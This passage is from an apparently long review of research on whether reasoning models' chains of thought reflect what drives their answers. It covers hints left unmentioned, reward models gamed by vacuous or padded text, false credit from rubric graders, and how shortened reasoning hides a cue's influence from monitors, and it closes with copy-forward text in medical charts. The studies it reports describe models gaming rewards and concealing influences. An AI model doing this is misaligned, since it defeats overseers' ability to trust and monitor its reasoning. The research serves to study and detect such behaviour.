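In the tests described so far, researchers don't know in advance the true reasons for the model's answer. They can supply a known reason by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that most colleagues favour option A. If the model's answer changes to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the hint appears as a reason in the chain of thought.

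Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier evaluations had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

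This is the most direct evidence that a chain of thought can leave out something that affected the answer. But it covers only the hint's influence, and a chain that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. Some answers would have changed even without the hint, because models do not always answer the same way twice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues adjust for this when they measure how often a monitor detects a hint's influence. A chain can also reveal that the model used a hint without saying so, as in METR's example of the dream about 16.

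The test becomes less informative as models improve. Mayne and colleagues point out that it depends on hints changing models' answers, which happens less often with newer models. If a hint no longer changes any answers, researchers can't test whether the chain of thought discloses its influence.

### Self-checks and changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check". A grader looking for careful reasoning would probably reward such phrases, so it matters whether they affect the model's answer.

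Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 categories, using a language model for most of the labelling. They found that when models double-checked an answer they had already reached, the check was usually shallow and rarely led to a real revision. But when the researchers prompted models to reflect more fully in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, the models corrected 43.

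Rare revisions don't prove that the checks are for show, since a check on a correct answer should leave it unchanged. Chen and colleagues also classified the text by how it looked and didn't test whether it affected the answer. Zhao and colleagues provide some causal evidence by altering numbers earlier in a chain while leaving a correct self-check in place. The model sometimes used the check to recover the right answer and sometimes ignored it and gave a wrong one.

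The text is a better guide to the model's beliefs when it records a change of mind. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark places where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or stated a realisation. In one question about Python, the probe favoured an answer that fitted an older version of the language until the model wrote about the difference between versions. Then both the text and the probe's prediction changed. According to the abstract of *Reasoning Theater*, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

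The results support a weaker claim, that visible changes of mind mostly accompany real uncertainty, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that anything changed at that point. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These responses had 0.020 changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. If both groups wrote equally long chains, about a quarter of all visible changes of mind came from the high-confidence responses. Boppana and colleagues also found no reliable link in timing between individual changes of mind and shifts in the probe. On recall questions, R1's changes of mind tended to follow these shifts, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before them.

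A change of strategy may not improve a model's answer, even when the model is really uncertain. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million chains of thought from fairly small models at different stages of reinforcement learning. Only about 6.3% contained a shift in strategy, training did not make shifts more common, and they seldom improved accuracy. The researchers see these shifts as symptoms of instability. However, prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 8.4 points.

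### Whether reinforcement learning makes the steps matter more

Basu and Chakraborty draw a much more favourable conclusion about models trained with reinforcement learning to reason. They tested 16 models and concluded that only these consistently used their written steps. The table gives some of their results, with necessity first and sufficiency second.

| Model | Their description | Film reviews | School mathematics |
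|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | trained with reinforcement learning | 88.3% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | trained with reinforcement learning | 39.8% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | general-purpose | 0.1% / 98.2% | 8.8% / 80.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | general-purpose | 0.3% / 98.9% | 10.9% / 88.9% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | reasons, but without this training | 1.4% / 96.8% | 15.7% / 83.1% |
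| Nemotron-Ultra | reasons, but without this training | 6.4% / 68.0% | 88.7% / 11.1% |

These differences are large, but the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused them. The models differ in size, training data and much else, and the descriptions of their training are doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode. They classified it by its behaviour, so its low score can't also be evidence about the training. They list GPT-OSS as a general-purpose model, although Boppana and colleagues study it as a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1-32B is a smaller model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output. Nemotron-Ultra, supposedly trained without the reinforcement learning in question, scores about as high as o4-mini on mathematics.

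The o4-mini result also looks like a measurement error. In the sufficiency test on film reviews, the model saw the review and one sentence of reasoning, and had to answer "positive" or "negative". Guessing would have matched its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it in only 1.6% of cases. Most likely, the program that extracted answers often failed to find one in the model's output. Such failures would also inflate necessity, since a missing answer counts as a changed one. This had already happened on a news-classification task in the same study, where correcting the program cut Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

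Commercial models such as o4-mini pose a further problem. OpenAI does not publish o4-mini's raw chain of thought, so Basu and Chakraborty could delete sentences only from its visible response. The model may also have done hidden reasoning before answering each altered prompt.

Comparisons within one family of models are more informative. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on R1's output. Agreement between the internal reading and the text barely changed at 7 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 points at 14 billion and fell by 10.6 points at 32 billion. Excluding one outlying set of problems reduces the fall at 32 billion to 1.2 points. The kinds of mismatch changed more clearly at that size. Confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, and strong contradictions between the internal reading and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

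Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training, in which a model imitates example responses, can lower faithfulness even when accuracy doesn't fall. Their measure may penalise models that have learned to spot and reject flawed reasoning, so part of the drop might reflect better self-correction. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of one model, Olmo 3, and found signs that its explanations became more predictive over the later stages of training, though those stages include more than reinforcement learning. The effect therefore has no consistent direction in the better-controlled studies, and it probably depends on the reward, the task and the test.

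### Performative text without a score on style

A model can write performative text even if its grader doesn't reward the appearance of careful reasoning. Boppana and colleagues attribute their findings to developers optimising standard reasoning models for the outcome reward. That reward usually doesn't fall when a model writes too much or fails to mention that the answer is already settled.

The researchers report no reward for deliberate-looking text in the training of R1 or GPT-OSS, but they note that DeepSeek used a complicated, multi-part reward for R1. Either model's training could still have included a style score that isn't publicly known. The ordinary chat models in the step-level study are less useful here because developers commonly train such models on people's preferences between whole responses, which can include preferences about how the working reads.

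Performative text from a model trained with a record score is not, by itself, evidence against the score. Researchers need a baseline, and the same model before training is a poor one. Training makes problems easier for the model, and Boppana and colleagues found more performative text on easier questions, so the outcome reward alone could increase it. A better baseline is a second copy of the model, trained on the same problems to similar accuracy with the weight on the record score set to zero. Researchers also have to test both copies on the same questions, since switching from hard questions to recall questions raised R1's result from 0.012 to 0.417.

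## What happens when a model's written reasoning is scored

A process reward model scores each step of written reasoning, so a developer can use it to reward the working as well as the answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used these scores as the whole reward, dropping the outcome reward from the formula for R and keeping only the record score. They measured accuracy separately, so they could see whether text that scored better also led to more correct answers.

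### Step scores as the only reward

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for secondary-school students. One of their two graders was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The reward was its estimate after the last step. During training the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. They describe the resulting text as elaborate but flawed.

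The researchers then tested how much of the gain depended on wording. On problems from the 2025 contest, which the model had not seen in training, its solutions averaged 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions, aiming to keep the mathematics the same, the average fell to 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which the researchers attribute to style.

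This reading assumes that the rephrasing left the content intact. If it garbled or dropped a step, some of the 0.169 drop is a fair penalty for damaged mathematics. In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase ordinary solutions and check that the operations, results and logic still matched. Scores fell by only 0.02 on average, so rephrasing normally lowers scores by far less than 0.169. But that test used a larger Skywork grader, with 7 billion parameters, and left out rephrasings that failed the check. The researchers report no such check for the trained model's solutions, and a rewriter could easily repair or drop a step that made no sense. Rephrasing the untrained model's solutions as well, and scoring them with the same grader, would have shown how much of the drop comes from rephrasing.

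The other 57% of the gain remained after the wording was changed, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. It could come from the number or order of the steps, and accuracy barely changed. The small model could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little chance of raising its score by reasoning better, as a more capable model might have.

The other grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, judges whether each step is correct, and the reward was the lowest score any step received. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had stopped attempting the problems and wrote the same sentence every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake because it makes no mathematical claim. Since only the lowest score counted, adding another step could only lower the reward or leave it unchanged.

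An outcome reward would probably have prevented this collapse, since the sentence gives no answer. It would do less to prevent the text that the Skywork grader rewarded, because a model can attach elaborate working to a correct answer.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar collapse, in which a model learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that its grader scored highly. The labels in the grader's training data seem to have caused this. The researchers trained another grader by the same method, but with step labels from a process reward model that had learned without labelled examples. When they used this grader to train Qwen2.5-7B, the empty responses disappeared. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates process reward models as easier to game than graders that check the final result, and warns of a bias towards long text. The one-sentence collapse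 suggests that the direction of the bias depends on how the step scores are combined.

### Rubrics and false credit

Many tasks have no answer key. A question about a drug's side effects can have several good answers, so developers write a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted criteria, and another model checks which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reward, which in words is

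R = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the main side effect, 3 for advising the reader to see a doctor, and 2 for avoiding invented statistics. An answer that names the side effect and invents no statistics but doesn't advise seeing a doctor gets a reward of (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor raises the reward to 1.

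Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, in each field once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the graders with a panel of three leading models not used in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

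Every 25 training iterations, the researchers examined the criteria for which an answer had just started to earn credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate covers only new credit, so 65% does not mean that most of an answer's total score was false. The figures are probably too low, because credit that even one panel model accepted did not count as exploitation.

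Unlike the experiment with step scores, this one also covered larger models. In medicine with the weak grader, the share of new credit that was false also started near 39% for the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and it rose by about 25 points in each. The larger models wrote better answers by the panel's standard, but this share grew just as fast.

The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer had left unstated. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

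One criterion in the medical data requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A grader could wrongly give credit to an answer that states the first half but doesn't mention dilution. The grader could also credit an answer that says only that haemoglobin readings often fall in pregnancy, by inferring the reason, or one that says only that the blood changes during pregnancy, which is true but doesn't meet the criterion.

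The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but in nearly the same mix of the three kinds. Better graders may therefore make fewer mistakes of the same kinds. Credit for unstated content is especially damaging for a reasoning record, because the point of the record is to state the reasons. Garfinkel's clinic staff could use what they knew of the clinic to fill the gaps in a terse folder, but a grader that fills such gaps for a model removes the incentive to write the reasons down.

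### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

Even correct grading can favour a worse answer if the rubric leaves things out. When the panel models used the rubric, they chose answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

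| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and longer answers contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. A likely reason for these changes is that the rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The share of criteria met rose most for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

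However, the judges without a rubric were told to count false claims and to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. Part of the reversal therefore reflects different priorities, which most patients would probably share. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and they call the link between the rubric's weights and the loss of quality a correlation. The panel models also agree imperfectly with human experts, about as well as the experts agree with each other in similar work.

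### Changing the rubric at every step

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and proposed a remedy. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers used for training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers every 20 steps as a check. With ordinary training on medical questions, the stronger grader's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising, to 72%. Late in training, the model's answers consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

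Rubric Dropout removes a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step, usually 30–50%, and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same reduced rubric for every answer in a GRPO group so that their scores are comparable. A habit that satisfies one common criterion then earns no reward whenever that criterion is removed.

Randomly dropping criteria adds noise to the training signal, especially for answers that depend on a single heavy criterion, but on average it does not change which answers training favours. If *f* is the chance of dropping each criterion, the added variance is *f*(1 − *f*) times the sum of the squared contributions to an answer's lead over its group. One criterion that contributes 4 points gives a sum of 16, while four criteria that contribute 1 point each give a sum of 4. Both answers have the same lead, but the first has four times the added variance,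 which should slow the learning of narrow tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

The gains were modest. Between steps 400 and 600, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. It made no difference for the smallest model in medicine. Scores still fell after their peak, by 16.4 points in science compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Each result comes from a single training run.

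Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria state the same requirement and each is independently dropped half the time, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, so that the whole requirement disappears half the time. This further improved the stronger grader's scores.

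Stopping earlier would have helped more than dropout did. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with dropout. But a developer has to know when the peak has arrived, and the stronger grader costs about 20 times as much as the training grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the difference closely tracked the panel's score and was smallest within 100 training steps of that score's peak.

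The same test suggests that the model scored poorly mainly because it didn't have the rubric's criteria. The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics, by the panel's standard, when its prompt included the criteria. Without the criteria, it never scored above 0.38 at any point in training with the weak grader.

### Rubrics for the chain of thought

Both rubric studies scored the answers that models gave, not their chains of thought. Graders would probably make the same mistakes on chains of thought, since a grader can infer an unstated step just as it can infer an unstated fact. The consequences might differ, because a long answer wastes the reader's time, while a long chain of thought may help the model reach the right answer.

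Developers apply rubrics to chains of thought. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) includes a typical grading prompt as a baseline for a more detailed method. Under this prompt, the grader must ignore the final answer, avoid rewarding length for its own sake, and consider whether the reasoning understands the user's intent, avoids unsupported assumptions and is consistent. The grader then picks one of five ratings, from "very poor" to "excellent". The prompt has no criterion for whether the reasoning produced the answer.

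A score's name can hide this omission. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) defines faithfulness, one of its rubric items, as internal consistency without leaps or hidden shortcuts. A model that took its answer from a hint and then wrote a clean derivation could get full marks on this item. A developer who used the item as a reward would favour the clean derivation over an honest account of a messy process.

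Some rubric designers have tried to block the obvious shortcuts. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) scores mathematical reasoning on understanding of the problem, strategy, coherence, calculation and support for the answer. It also trains the grader on pairs of sound and flawed reasoning about the same problem. The aim is to stop text from scoring well merely because it is fluent, is long or happens to reach the right answer. This deals with false fluency better than an instruction alone would, but the score still measures the quality of the text.

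*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) ties the rubric to whether answers are right. The model samples several attempts at a question and proposes criteria for the reasoning. A criterion counts only if attempts that meet it tend to be right and some attempts fail it. For an invented example, suppose five of eight attempts are right, and the reasoning includes a units check in four of those five and one of the other three. The correlation between checking units and being right is about 0.47, so the criterion would count if the threshold were 0.3. If all eight attempts included a units check, the criterion would not count, because no attempt would fail it.

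This rule has two useful consequences. If a model learns to add a phrase to every attempt, the criterion that rewards the phrase stops varying and no longer counts. If every attempt is right, correctness doesn't vary, so the correlation can't be computed and presumably no criterion counts. That would remove the style score from all-correct groups, where GRPO otherwise gives it full influence. But the rule can't show that meeting a criterion caused the right answer, because a model may check its units more often when it is already solving the problem correctly.

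*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that confident wording can make a model judge's verdict more favorable even though the true success rate stays the same.

### Rewards for shorter reasoning

The October 2026 study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues covers three methods of shortening reasoning and three models. Their measure of faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The table gives the change in percentage points for each setting.

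| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at a fixed length, no record score | −0.2 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| Reward for being shorter than other attempts | +3.3 | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Target length, tested at 512 tokens | +0.8 | −7.2 | −16.6 |
| Target length, tested at 1,000 tokens | −3.5 | −7.8 | −16.8 |
| Target length, tested at 3,000 tokens | −4.6 | −6.0 | −18.2 |

The first row is the closest thing the study has to a control. The cut-off did the least harm overall, which is some evidence against including length in the record score. But the comparison isn't clean, because the cut-off also shortened the text less than most of the other methods did. It shortened Qwen3-8B's chains of thought by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29%.

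The losses came mostly from inconsistent answers, not from the shorter text. Olmo3-7B lost the most with the longest target. To measure inconsistency, the researchers asked each model every question ten times and calculated the best score any predictor could reach. For Olmo3-7B with the longest target, that score fell from 73.0% to 47.1%.

Before training, Olmo3-7B's reasoning scored 38.4 of a possible 73.0 points, or about 53%. After training, the possible score was 47.1. The same rate would have given about 24.8 points, but the reasoning scored 20.3, so roughly three quarters of the loss came from inconsistency and the rest from less informative text. Inconsistency explained more than half the loss in eight of the 11 settings.

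The chain of thought itself got worse mainly in cases where a small change to the question altered the model's answer. In 10 of the 15 settings, reading it lowered predictors' accuracy on these cases by 3 to 8 points more after training than before.

Monitorability held up much better. The researchers added a cue to the prompt, such as the user's political views or a remark about what most doctors think. A monitor then read only the chain of thought and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. Because the model would have given some answers even without the cue, the researchers estimated how many answers the cue had changed.

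Suppose a cue raises the share of attempts that give the suggested answer from 10% to 40%. The cue then accounts for at least (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 75% of the suggested answers given when it is present. A monitor that flags 60% of all the suggested answers given with the cue gets a detection score of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. To penalize false alarms, this score is multiplied by the geometric mean of the monitor's accuracy on attempts without the cue and its accuracy on attempts where the cue was present but did not change the answer. If both accuracies are 0.9, the final score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

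When the cue was the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, although some chains of thought were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest usually opened by mentioning the user's opinion, which takes only a sentence. Misleading medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. With the 512-token target, the score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62, and the scores for the other two models also fell by more than 0.2. The drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's chains of thought than on their final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B with the cut-off, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

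The shortened text hid the cue's influence in different ways. In one question, a 15-year-old develops rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery and needs dantrolene, but the prompt suggests that doctors usually choose cyproheptadine. The original Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine and gave the suggestion as its reason. After training with the 512-token target, it chose the same drug and gave clinical reasons. Across all such questions, the monitor judged that 40% of this model's cue-following responses had ignored the cue, compared with 6% before training.

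Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as added support. It argued for the suggested answer on medical grounds and then mentioned that colleagues agreed. The share of these cases rose from 11% to 37%. A reader can still see the colleagues' view in the text but has little reason to think it caused the answer.

Training could also make a model more suggestible. A remark about what doctors usually diagnose raised the probability of the suggested answer by 25 percentage points in the original Olmo3-7B, and by 39 points after training that rewarded attempts for being shorter than others. A monitor can score just as well on the more suggestible model, because the score measures whether the text reveals the influence, not how strong the influence is.

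Earlier research on length penalties gave mixed results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability when they penalized word count, although the models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks. None of these studies covers long tasks in which a model acts over many steps. Lewis-Lim and colleagues could not test such tasks because the models they could train were too weak.

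All these rewards put pressure on the length of the text, but not on its subject. Penalising unwanted thoughts can stop a model from mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself, according to Baker and colleagues (2025), as cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues.

### Whether high scores go to text that others can use

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a good reward model already favours reasoning that a reader can follow, using small models as the readers. They showed a weaker model the first part of a chain of thought that had led to a correct answer, then let it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer parts. The text's transfer utility is the weaker model's average accuracy across all the cut-off points. If the weaker model fails until it has seen 60% of the steps and succeeds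 from then on, the transfer utility is about 0.4.

The study covered 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Three reward models scored them, including the Qwen grader that had rewarded the empty opening sentence. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores for individual chains of thought were almost unrelated to transfer utility, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.02.

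The scores therefore give little indication of how useful correct reasoning is to a weaker reader. Training on them could still raise or lower transfer utility, since a correlation among existing texts does not predict what a model will write once it is rewarded for higher scores. The comparison covered only correct reasoning, which may have narrowed the range of scores and weakened any correlation. The readers were models with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and people may find different text helpful.

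Roytburg and colleagues found a modest negative correlation (−0.39) between a model's accuracy and its transfer utility, which remained when they controlled for length. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first with an accuracy of 70%.

This matters for oversight if a weaker model has to check a stronger one. In mathematics, when a small monitor flagged reasoning as wrong, it was much more likely to be right if the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation across models was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On the science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because checking those answers takes factual knowledge that the small monitors lacked, however clearly the steps were written.

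## Copied and defensive text in medical notes

An electronic medical chart keeps every earlier note, and some systems log whether the author typed, copied or imported each character. Researchers can therefore measure how much of a note its author wrote that day, which is a first clue to whether the note reflects that day's decisions.

### Three days of one patient's notes

Hospital doctors usually write a progress note on each patient every day. Copy-forward means copying text from an earlier note into a new one. Many record systems let a doctor copy the whole note and then edit it.

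In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman comes into hospital on Monday with pneumonia and a kidney injury caused by dehydration. Her creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, is about twice the normal level. The doctor gives her fluids, stops her blood-pressure tablets because they can strain injured kidneys, and orders an ultrasound scan.

| Day | State of her kidneys | Creatinine, imported automatically | Entry under "acute kidney injury" | Newly typed text |
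|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Injured | 2.1 | Creatinine 2.1. Give fluids, hold tablets, will obtain ultrasound. | The whole entry |
| Tuesday | Recovering, scan normal | 1.4 | Same as Monday | "Antibiotics day 2. Breathing easier." |
| Wednesday | Recovered | 0.9 | Same as Monday | "Antibiotics day 3. Home tomorrow." |

The kidney entry was accurate on Monday. By Wednesday, the note contains two different creatinine levels, lists Tuesday's scan as still to be done, and shows a resolved problem as active. A doctor who knows the patient will ignore the old entry, but a colleague who prepares her discharge papers from Wednesday's note may send her home without the tablets she now needs again.

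Real notes contain the same kind of text. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) describes a note whose plan said "will obtain MRI" although the note already gave the scan's results. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) describes a more serious case. An admission note said that the patient would receive heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Staff copied this statement for four days, but nobody ordered the drug, and the patient later returned to hospital with a clot in the lung. The repeated plan had probably come to look like evidence that someone had carried it out.

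### How much of the chart is copied

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) reports the largest count of duplicated text in medical notes. It covers all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a health system in Pennsylvania, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program marked any ten consecutive words as duplicated if they had already appeared in the same order in that patient's record. Of the 33 billion words in the notes, 50.1% were duplicated.

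The method treats a paraphrase as new text, so it misses some repetition. It also counts standard template wording as repetition, though nobody chose to copy it. A 2017 study by Wang and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine used the record system's log to separate typed, copied and imported text in 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians. In a typical note, the clinicians had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%, according to ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation. Imported text, like the creatinine result in the example, can be up to date even if the author never looked at it.

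Copying appears to be increasing. At Penn Medicine, the duplicated share of four common types of note rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the program may have compared notes only with others in the collection. A note from early 2015 would then have had few earlier notes to match, while one from 2020 could have had five years of them.

A log of how each character entered the note avoids this problem. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used such a log to analyse 60,127 progress notes written between 2017 and 2022 in an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. In notes by residents (doctors in specialist training), the copied share of the text rose from 42% to 56%, while the typed or dictated share fell from 18% to 9%. Their notes grew by 21%, to a median of about 11,000 characters. Senior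 doctors' notes were much shorter, and their copied share did not change significantly.

### Errors in the copied text

Grattan and colleagues also checked 180 of the residents' notes from 2022 by hand. A single reviewer compared the copied text with laboratory results, imaging reports, signed orders and the log of drugs given. After excluding seven notes, the researchers counted 521 errors, or about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

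They sorted the errors into three kinds. In 320 cases, the text left out something that had happened, such as a current order for an antibiotic. In 143, the text contradicted the other records. One note listed a sedating drug as withheld when the patient was still receiving it. The remaining 58 were "temporal" errors, statements that were no longer true, such as a plan to stop a heart drug that the team had since restarted.

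Only temporal errors became more common as the copied share of a note rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). The true number of outdated statements may be higher than 58. The researchers classed "No new imaging", copied from a two-day-old note, as a contradiction because the patient had since had two X-rays, but the statement fits the definition of a temporal error equally well.

The study is better evidence that copied text contains many errors than that copying causes them. The reviewer checked only copied text, so we can't compare its error rate with that of typed text. A tired doctor typing from memory might also leave out the antibiotic. The reviewer could also have counted an error when a doctor changed an order soon after signing the note. But the count may be too low, because much of a note can't be checked this way, including what the patient complained of that morning.

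The researchers also didn't assess whether the errors mattered to patients, but Payne and colleagues did so on a small scale. In their sample of hospital notes from Seattle, the median note was 66% similar to the previous day's. One physician judged that the repeated text posed some risk, usually minimal, in 23 of 88 pairs of notes, and a second round of reviews found the same in 5 of 29. Neither round found a major risk, but samples this small could easily miss a rare, serious error like the one with heparin.

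Copied text can also hide a correct entry. MacDonald's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a patient who could no longer move either leg. A nurse recorded this on day 9 in hospital and added that the team knew. The patient did not have another scan until day 13. It showed a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord, and the patient was left almost completely paralysed below the neck. MacDonald presents the case as an example of misused copied and automatically generated text, although one case can't show how much the text contributed to the delay.

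### Why clinicians copy

For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), Corby, Ash and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians at the Portland institution in 2023. Most of the reasons the clinicians gave for copying were practical. One called copy-forward "the backbone of all (in-)patient charting" because it helps the next member of the team continue the patient's care. Others copied radiology reports word for word to avoid introducing mistakes. Many mentioned lack of time, and a senior doctor called the tools "a survival mechanism".

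All 22 interviewees said that copying can make notes less accurate, and many called it a "necessary evil". They also mentioned legal, regulatory and payment requirements for what a note must contain. The interviewees were volunteers, and the institution was discussing whether to restrict copying at the time, which may have encouraged them to defend the practice.

It is less clear that copying saves time. Grattan and colleagues cite research in outpatient clinics in which copying did not help doctors finish their charts sooner and was sometimes associated with delays. This doesn't prove that copying slows doctors down, because those who are already behind may copy more. Stewart, Kahn and colleagues, in *Internal Medicine Progress Note Writing Attitudes and Practices*, raise the concern that copying a note forward bypasses the thinking that writing one prompts. If so, copying could affect the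 doctor's decisions as well as the record.

Steinkamp and colleagues regard duplication as a rational response to the way electronic charts work. Each visit needs a new document, and each clinician has to write a separate one, so a fact that stays true for years, such as an old heart operation, disappears from view unless someone repeats it. Both requirements seem to contribute to duplication, since 54.1% of the duplicated text came from the same author and 45.9% from someone else.

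The differences between types of note support this explanation. Physicians' progress notes and nurses' care plans, which must be comprehensive and need updating at least daily, consist mostly of duplicated text. Notes on single events contain much less of it, but the information is spread across more notes. A telephone note adds 42 new words on average, so a reader needs about 12 to find 500, while one admission note on a patient's history and examination contains about 800 new words.

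Fear of reviewers alone would not produce these differences. Surgeons have good reason to worry about lawsuits, but their operative notes contain relatively little duplicated text because each one describes an event that happened once. Graders may still contribute indirectly by helping to create the demand for a full note every day, which the Seattle hospitals' bylaws require. Because grading is only one cause of copied text, a chart full of it is weak evidence that the author was writing for a reviewer.

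### Writing for a possible lawsuit

Defensive charting is more closely connected to grading. It means writing a note partly or mainly to protect the author if a patient later sues or complains. The reasoning follows the familiar maxim "not documented, not done".

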